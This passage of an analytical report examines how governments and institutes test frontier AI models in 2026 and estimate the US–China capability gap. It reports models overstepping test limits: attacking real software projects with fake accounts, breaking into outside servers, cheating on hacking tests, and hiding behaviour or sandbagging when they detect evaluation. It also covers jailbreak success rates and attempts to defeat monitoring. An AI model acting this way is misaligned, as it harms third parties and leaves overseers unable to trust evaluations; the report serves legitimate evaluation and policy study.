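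The White House had presented the accord in September alongside an executive order on "super intelligence". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The auditors could give the public another source of information about the models, depending on how much access they get and whether they may publish what they find. But the companies will hire them to examine the companies' own safety, so their work will not show whether the NSA's benchmark is any good.

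## Testing that depends on the developer and the model

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no power to make an American company hand over an unreleased model. It tests what developers choose to share, and leading companies have given it early access, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Because it publishes many of its results, outsiders can judge its work more easily than the American government's classified tests. Its tests can still mislead if the company withholds something important or if the model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

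### What a developer hands over

The developer decides which version of a model to share for testing. UK AISI often receives a snapshot, a copy saved while the company is still working on the model. In spring 2026, UK AISI tested snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 before their release. A snapshot may differ from the model the public later gets and from the one the company's own staff are using by then.

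The tester also needs to know which safeguards are switched on. Developers add filters that block dangerous requests. A test with the filters on measures what an ordinary customer could do, and removing them brings the result closer to the model's full ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that in July 2026 UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its models for general release.

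Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A tester who can read this text may learn why a model did something and whether it suspected it was being tested. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and could see its reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran a few tests itself but based its assessment mainly on the information from Anthropic and on what it already knew about earlier models.

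METR used the model through an API, a connection to a model running on computers the tester does not control, so it never held the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Some of the developer's findings also stay inside the company. Anthropic removed passages from the public version of its risk report on Mythos Preview because they could help people misuse the model or reveal commercial secrets. Its internal "Stress-Testing Team" received the missing text.

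Developers can also control what outside reviewers publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. They state that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They expect better terms in future because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators. There is no sign that the veto distorted this review, but if companies have this right, the public sees only the reviews they allow.

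The Western scientists who heard the Soviet explanation of the Sverdlovsk outbreak had a similar problem, because Soviet officials had chosen the witnesses and data presented to them. METR was better placed because it could run some of its own tests on Mythos 5.1 and compare the results with Anthropic's figures.

### Models used only inside the company

Governments usually test a model shortly before its release, but by then the company may have been using it for some time. This matters most if the model speeds up the company's own research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI is making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. A company could therefore gain a large advantage, or lose control of a system, before any outsider has examined the model. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally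 broke into Hugging Face's servers.

Good results from released models reveal very little about a stronger model the company has not released. If no outsider tests that model, the detection probability is zero, and the government has to estimate the model's capabilities from other evidence, such as trends in earlier models or the company's statements.

UK AISI has some access to what happens inside companies. In July 2026 it described attempts by its specialists to defeat the monitoring systems that frontier developers use internally. This work can show whether a company would notice if a model misbehaved, but not how capable the company's unreleased models are.

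### What UK AISI found in 2026

UK AISI has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023 and has had to keep making the tests harder. For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, it tested the model on capture-the-flag challenges and a simulated attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview completed 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges, according to a summary by the security blog appsecadventures (2026). No model could complete any of these challenges before April 2025.

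The simulated attack, called "The Last Ones", had 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A month later UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on the repeated attack could be chance, because ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that could complete an attack one time in ten would fail all ten attempts about 35 per cent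 of the time, and a careless reader might then conclude that the model could not complete the attack at all.

Tests can also be too easy to measure very strong models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had saturated UK AISI's hacking tasks, leaving too few hard ones to measure the models properly. The institute could tell that the models were better than the earlier trend predicted, but its estimates of how much better were very uncertain.

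Another set of tests examined what models choose to do. UK AISI had models work as a coding assistant inside an AI company and watched for attempts to sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage by four frontier models. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, UK AISI added a test in which the model took over partway through an act of sabotage and could see the earlier reasoning and actions. It found no case of a model starting sabotage by itself, but it could not rule out that the models had behaved well because they suspected a test.

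### The incident in July

In July 2026, UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as it normally did at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits of the test and affected real people or organisations.

In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI found that the attempt had caused no real-world harm, published an incident report on 4 August, and stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests.

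The number of runs affected what the institute could learn. If the model misbehaves in 9 of every 43 runs on average, there is about a 10 per cent chance that ten runs would show no misbehaviour. A behaviour that occurs in only 1 per cent of runs has about a 65 per cent chance of not appearing in 43 runs.

Models from more than one company showed this behaviour. In September, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

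### Washington asks to go first

UK AISI's access depends on the American government as well as on the companies. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations without first giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

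On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Stan writes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. An American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the request being news in September, although American agencies may have tested the earlier models first without anyone saying so.

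The policy did not last long. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Straits Times on 12 October, reported that the administration had dropped the request. Its only source was the Telegraph, and neither the White House nor the companies had immediately commented. But Anthropic's later safety report on its next model, Mythos 5.2, supports the story because it contains a section on testing by UK AISI.

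The gap in access affected an important model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) that the model and its public version had the "strongest overall cyber capabilities" of any it had released. METR had examined how well the model could do AI research rather than its hacking skills. If American agencies tested those skills, they published nothing, so outsiders had to rely mostly on Anthropic's own results.

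The White House had a reasonable argument for going first, because a government might want time to repair its networks before more people could use a powerful hacking tool. But a second team can catch what the first one missed. A British test done after the release still informs the public, but it is too late to change the company's decision.

American agencies can lose access too. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 23 June 2026, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, that parts of the National Security Agency could no longer use Mythos 5. An agency that loses a model as a working tool may still be able to test it through another arrangement, but the episode shows how fragile access can be when someone else hosts the model. That access can end overnight, whereas an analyst can keep studying a satellite photograph for years.

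### What governments learn because companies tell them

Several companies admitted in 2026 that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September and examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

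These admissions deserve some trust because they embarrassed the companies that made them. The incidents also left Anthropic less certain about its own models, and it raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that their misaligned behaviour would cause a catastrophe. A government that relied on the earlier rating would have had little chance of correcting it sooner, because the evidence was in the company's own records.

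In the British incident, by contrast, UK AISI had run the test itself, so it could study what the model had done without waiting for Anthropic to report the problem.

Governments also learned from companies about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described weaknesses they had reported to the American government. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

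Government specialists can check a reported weakness by trying it, but it is harder for them to check whether a company has reported everything it found. Iraq's declarations to inspectors in the 1990s had the same limit, since they could prove that something existed but not that the list was complete. The similarity ends there, because these companies volunteered information that nobody had accused them of hiding.

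Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about dangerous abilities they discover in their models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that it could restrict a powerful model without warning, and a company might fear the same treatment if it tells officials what it found. But it might also decide that the punishment would be worse if officials found out later.

### What the law requires developers to report

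California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, makes some of this reporting compulsory. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify what they claim. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. The European Union's AI Act also imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how they can comply.

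| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| At release | Publish a report on the model; large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk | Under the code, send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards |
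| Models used only internally | Large developers send the state a summary of catastrophic risks, normally every three months | Mostly outside the Act until the company puts the model on the EU market |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

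SB 53's rule on internal models is unusual because it covers systems that no customer or outside tester has seen. But the state receives a summary from the company rather than the model itself. The law also exempts these summaries and the incident reports from public records requests, so independent researchers cannot compare them with other evidence.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. It requires a report if a catastrophic risk causes harm, or if the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that broke into a company's servers during a test and hurt nobody would probably not qualify, and neither would the discovery of a weakness in cryptography.

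The EU's code is broader in this respect because it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches connected with a model, which signatories must report within five days. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also has powers that UK AISI lacks. It can demand information from a developer and, in some circumstances, access to a model to run its own evaluation.

The federal government has also moved towards compulsory reporting. On 9 October President Trump's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Such rules make officials more likely to hear about incidents that a company has noticed, but do little about those it has missed or judged too minor to report.

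### When the model notices the test

Unlike a missile, a model can affect its own assessment. Frontier models now often recognise when they are being tested, and the following measurements from 2026 suggest how common this has become.

| Model | What the assessors counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cases in Anthropic's main behavioural tests in which the model privately considered that it was being tested | About 29% |
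| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Cases in Anthropic's automated audit in which awareness of a test appeared to influence a choice | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | Cases in which the model considered that it might be in one of UK AISI's alignment evaluations | 96% |

The first figure comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, and the last from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The three shares do not form a trend, because the assessors used different tests and counted different things. A model can also consider that something may be a test without being sure of it or acting on it.

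The 43 per cent figure is more direct evidence of an effect. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions. A second model then scored each case from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. The same method gave 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Cheema complains that Anthropic did not estimate how the model would have behaved without this awareness, or even whether its behaviour would have been better or worse. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how much to adjust the results.

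OpenAI has found the same tendency in its own models. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a model that detects a test may give the answers its evaluators expect.

Small details can reveal to a model that it is being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting an AI agent in a closed-off part of its own research system. Despite precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

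A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. During the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated. A model that reasons this way might attack in a test but hold back in ordinary use, so the test would raise a false alarm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour on these grounds. They found that the people were real and that the model's reasons for thinking otherwise were invalid.

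### Sandbagging and weak elicitation

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most in tests of what it tends to do. In tests of what it can do, deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) and weak elicitation are greater dangers.

There is good evidence that models can sandbag, but much less that they do so unprompted. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) summarised the institute's tests of more than 30 models. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the institute found that models could sometimes underperform when asked to, but had no evidence that any had tried it spontaneously. Those tests are now a year old and covered weaker models than the current ones. They could also have missed spontaneous sandbagging, because a model that sandbagged well would look like one that lacked the skill.

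Weak elicitation is probably more common. UK AISI reported in 2026 that standard tests limit how much computing power an agent can use, and that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears and which tasks it can solve. A tester with a small budget may therefore report that a model cannot do something that a well-funded attacker could make it do.

Cheating can raise a model's score, and this need not cancel out the effect of too little computing time, which can lower it. UK AISI found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, and it treats the rates it detected as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases. In one test, which a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

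### A worked example

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model would sabotage a certain kind of work in ordinary use. If it would, and it behaved the same way in a test, one run would catch the sabotage 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that in 96 per cent of runs, the figure UK AISI found for Mythos 5.2, the model considers that it may be in a test. The tester runs the test once and sees no sabotage.

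How much this result should reassure the tester depends on what the model does when it suspects a test. If it hides its behaviour in half of the runs where it suspects one, it behaves normally in the other half and in the 4 per cent of runs where it suspects nothing, a total of 52 per cent of runs. The detection probability is then 80 per cent of 52 per cent, or about 42 per cent. The last column is calculated with the formula for an empty search.

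| When it suspects a test, the model | Detection probability | Chance that it would sabotage work, after one clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves normally | 80% | 17% |
| Hides its behaviour half the time | 42% | 37% |
| Always hides its behaviour | 3% | 49% |

The tester sees the same clean result in every row. A high rate of awareness is therefore a reason to doubt the test, but it does not by itself show that the model is dangerous.

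Repeating the test could help even in the last row. If the 4 per cent of unsuspecting runs occurred at random, 100 runs would catch the sabotage about 96 per cent of the time, and 100 clean results would lower the tester's estimate from 50 per cent to about 4 per cent. But they probably do not occur at random. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Mythos Preview's awareness rose sharply in the situations that mattered most, such as when the model might resist being shut down. The few runs in which a model suspects nothing may be ones that give it no reason to misbehave, so hundreds of them would add little evidence.

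### Copying, rerunning and looking inside

A good reply to this pessimism is that a model is software, so testers can rerun it from the same starting point and change one detail at a time. Analysts in 1960 could not rerun the Soviet missile programme with one decision changed. Developers can also copy a model exactly, look at its internal activity and train it further to see what it can do.

UK AISI's investigation of the July incident shows the value of testing the model itself. Järviniemi and colleagues rebuilt the test as a simulation, ran Mythos 5 in it and questioned the model about what the task allowed. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked people in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. The original records alone could not have established either finding.

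Even so, newer models behaved better, and the two organisations that studied the incident most closely, UK AISI and Anthropic, disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Rerunning a test cannot easily settle this, because the model might recognise the test environment every time, just as a site might be warned before every inspection.

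One way around the problem is to examine the model's internal activity, which may reveal signs that it suspects a test even when its output doesn't mention one. But researchers can misinterpret this activity, and Anthropic's analysis did not establish how much awareness of being tested had changed the model's behaviour.

UK AISI tried out such methods for detecting sandbagging in December 2025. In an "auditing game", one team prepared a set of models, some of which deliberately did badly in certain conditions. Another team used ten methods to try to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that used the models' internal activity did somewhat better but could also be fooled.

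Further training worked best. Training on one correct example of the task was enough to restore the full performance of the models that had been holding back. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to a government that mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because it needs the higher score.

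These methods need more access than an API normally provides. A government using the developer's API can rerun a model as often as its time and budget allow, but it can examine the model's internal activity or retrain the model only if the developer agrees to help or hands over the weights.

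## United States estimates of Chinese AI models

Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, so American officials can study those models more closely than British testers can study most American ones. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computers and retrain it without asking the developer. For comparable access in 1958, an American analyst would have needed a working Soviet missile to take apart. But officials cannot learn from a published model what its developer is holding back, what the training cost or how many chips China has, so they still have to rely on indirect evidence for those questions.

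CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published assessments of at least six sets of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026. Three of them appeared after the White House gave the instruction to stop publishing. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described that instruction as covering the capabilities of leading AI models. In the months that followed, the public saw CAISI's scores for American models only where the centre compared them with Chinese ones.

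### Six assessments in a year

| Published | Chinese model and developer | What CAISI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | Best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Hacking, software, science and mathematics | Best Chinese model so far, but behind leading American ones |
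| 1 May 2026 | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Nine benchmarks in five subjects | About 8 months behind |
| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Nine benchmarks, plus security and safeguards | Level with an American model from December 2025; in hacking, with one from February 2026 |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Hacking only, jointly with UK AISI | Well below the best American models, above GLM-5.2 |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Hacking | Most capable open-weight model at hacking |

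The first assessment, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covered security and political content as well as ability. The security tests included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their material. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

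CAISI ran the Chinese and American models differently when it tested GLM-5.2. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's own benchmark results to check that it had set the model up correctly. It accessed the American models through their developers' APIs, with the outer safety filters switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores.

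Small choices still affected the results. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10 per cent lower. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Google's browser software into working attacks, CAISI reported a score of 21 per cent for GLM-5.2 on 8 July and 24 per cent in the joint report two weeks later.

Kimi K3 was harder to test because Moonshot had not yet released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench but did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20. On "The Last Ones", UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2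 and 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

A lag of eight months sounds like a direct measurement, but CAISI has to construct it. It uses a method from school examinations called item response theory, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model has an ability θ and a task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

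1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. This 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times those of V4 Pro. If GPT-5.5 solves half the tasks at a given difficulty, V4 Pro would solve about 7 per cent.

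CAISI converted the gap to months by finding when the best American models had performed as well as V4. The closest match was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. If the American frontier rose by 460 points in those eight months, it gained nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, the statistical error on V4's score, 28 points either way, equals about half a month.

The choice of tests mattered far more than that error. V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but it was eight months behind on tests that DeepSeek had not chosen.

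### Did CAISI choose tests that favoured the United States?

V4's deficit came mostly from three of CAISI's nine benchmarks. It scored 14 points below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking challenges, 16 below on PortBench, which tests rewriting programs in another language, and 17 below on abstract puzzles. On the other six, V4 ranged from five points behind to five points ahead. CAISI had developed two of the three benchmarks with the largest gaps, and had estimated V4's hacking score from only some of the challenges.

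The weighting increased the effect of the hacking challenges, the puzzles and PortBench. CAISI gives each of the five subjects equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its subject. Based on the nine published results, the hacking challenges and the puzzles would each carry a fifth of the total and PortBench a tenth. Together they would carry half, instead of the third they would have if all nine benchmarks counted equally. The full calculation also included some older benchmarks, so the real share was probably somewhat different.

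CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, which is a good answer to the charge that it picked tests V4 would fail. PortBench and the puzzles were not public, so V4 was less likely to have been trained on the answers. V4 did well on the three mathematics benchmarks, but these were too easy to separate the models, since all four in the comparison scored at least 90 per cent. A developer also has an incentive to publish the tests on which its model does best. V4's lag was probably closer to eight months than two, but an assessor who cared only about mathematics or science could reasonably have found almost no lag.

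CAISI's decision to give each model the same budget of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is more open to argument. It is fair for comparing skill, but a criminal's budget is in dollars, and a cheaper model can make more attempts for the same money. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

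Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being evaluated. CAISI could check whether a model had been holding back by retraining its downloaded weights. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the model only as released, with its built-in safeguards in place. It found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten exercises in writing attack code, so refusals are unlikely to explain the model's lower hacking scores.

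CAISI's wording sometimes favoured the American side. In December 2025, CAISI (2025) called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. Yet Kimi scored 51 per cent on CVE-Bench, one of the two hacking benchmarks, compared with DeepSeek's 37 per cent, and it beat every American model in the comparison on one mathematics test. It showed no improvement on the second hacking benchmark.

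Political statements went much further. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. After the Kimi K3 assessment, he told the public that the United States continued to lead, but didn't mention that K3 had completed a full simulated attack. Officials in 1959 likewise left out a qualification when they repeated analysts' missile figures without the word "arbitrary".

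The centre's instructions also determined which questions it asked. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, it was to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, and it lists "measuring foreign political bias in models" among its projects. A test that counts only Chinese government narratives cannot detect an American model's bias towards American government narratives.

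Even so, CAISI published results that did not suit the Commerce Secretary. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35 per cent less to use, on average, than DeepSeek's best. But in 2026 it compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the most competitive American model on price, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried had worked on GLM-5.2. An agency writing what the Commerce Secretary wanted would probably have left out the results favourable to Chinese models.

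### Other measurements of the lag

Foreign governments, private researchers and rival companies can download the same weights as CAISI and make competing estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines hacking benchmarks into an index. Barry used that index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to compare GLM-5.3 with the best models whose weights are secret. AISI made its own comparison for the British government.

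| Assessor | Model | Subject | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The six- and four-month figures for GLM-5.2 measure the time between its release and the releases of the American models that CAISI judged to be its equals. They do not prove that China caught up by two months between May and July, because the published results no longer included the abstract puzzles, on which V4 had done badly.

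UK AISI has better evidence of a trend. It previously measured a gap of 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It says its newer range is wide because the gap varies by type of task. GLM-5.2 matched a February 2026 model on short, narrow hacking tasks but only a November 2025 model on long simulated attacks. A single average would hide that the Chinese model was further behind on the tasks closest to a real intrusion.

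Anthropic produced the most alarming comparison. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and restricted its release. In simulated tests, simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

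Anthropic was assessing a competitor's model, and its findings reflected well on its own product. But others can repeat the tests, and some had already reached similar conclusions about the model's strength. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

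### What officials and Congress have concluded

The American intelligence agencies' public threat assessment of March 2025 dealt mainly with Chinese ambitions. The agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The measurements from 2026 neither confirm nor contradict that judgment, because a country can hold this ambition while its best public models are half a year behind.

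On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the newest official assessment, a joint report based on seven months of document requests, classified briefings and meetings with companies. The committees concluded that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to "remain safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly hacking.

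This is too strong as a claim about months. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in hacking, 6–7 months, is almost exactly the lag that the committees rejected, and UK AISI's range includes six months. The committees relied on Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which they dated to five months earlier. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so the interval was closer to four months, but the comparison covers only one kind of task.

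The committees had a stronger case against the word "safely". A model that is six months behind can still be dangerous if American models were already dangerous six months ago. The committees cite public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October with a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Because the weights are public, an attacker can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

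The committees also argued that much of China's apparent progress came from copying American models. Federal investigators had found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect American models' answers, which can be used to train other models. Benchmarks can't show how much of a model's ability came from this copying, because they measure only what the model can do. Forecasts of the gap between American and Chinese models depend in part on the answer, since better protection of American models might widen the gap if most of China's progress depends on copying, but would change little otherwise.

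### What outsiders still have to infer

An honest estimate of a model's training cost can span a wide range. DeepSeek startled investors by reporting that V3, released in December 2024, cost $5.576 million to train. The company based this figure on 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

Outsiders can check whether the reported hours are plausible. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter (a number in the model that it uses for a given word) for each token of training text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over the reported hours, each chip would have done about 330 trillion operations a second, a third of its theoretical maximum in standard 16-bit arithmetic. That rate is believable, so the hours are too, provided DeepSeek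 was truthful about the amount of text.

But the $5.6 million covers only the final run, as DeepSeek itself pointed out, and excludes earlier research and experiments. If these used one to five times as much computing as the final run, the total would be $11–33 million. Buying the 2,048 chips in the cluster DeepSeek used would have cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each, before any buildings or salaries. The range from $6 million to $61 million comes almost entirely from differences in what people count. An official who heard only the lowest figure could easily have concluded that chips no longer mattered.

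The stock of chips is harder to establish because no Chinese developer publishes a full inventory. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. These shares do not show who uses the chips, because Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries and smugglers may move chips elsewhere after customs officers record their arrival.

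The ratio is sensitive to these unknowns. If Chinese companies could use a third of the 18 per cent that went to other countries, China's share would rise to 16 per cent and the ratio would fall to 4.5 to one. If they could use none of it, and a quarter of the chips in China were idle, the ratio would be nearly ten to one. Both sets of assumptions are invented, but neither is absurd, and the resulting ratios differ by a factor of about two.

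Unreleased models also make the lag hard to estimate. The public lag compares released models, but a government wants to compare the best models each side has. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lag exceeds the public one by the difference. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, whereas Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after announcing it, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. With a public lag of 6.5 months, an American delay of 1–5 months and a Chinese delay of 0.5–3 months, the real lag would be 4.5–11 months. Those delays are guesses, and testing the public models more carefully would not make them more precise.

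Even what analysts can measure depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, American analysts would lose their best evidence at about the time they most wanted it.

### Who gains from each answer

The interests in AI are more complicated than those of the American armed services during the missile gap, because most groups can use any result to argue for their position.

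| Group | Large American lead | Small American lead | Chinese lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developers | Their products look better | They can ask for public support and action against copying | They can ask for emergency help, but may lose customers |
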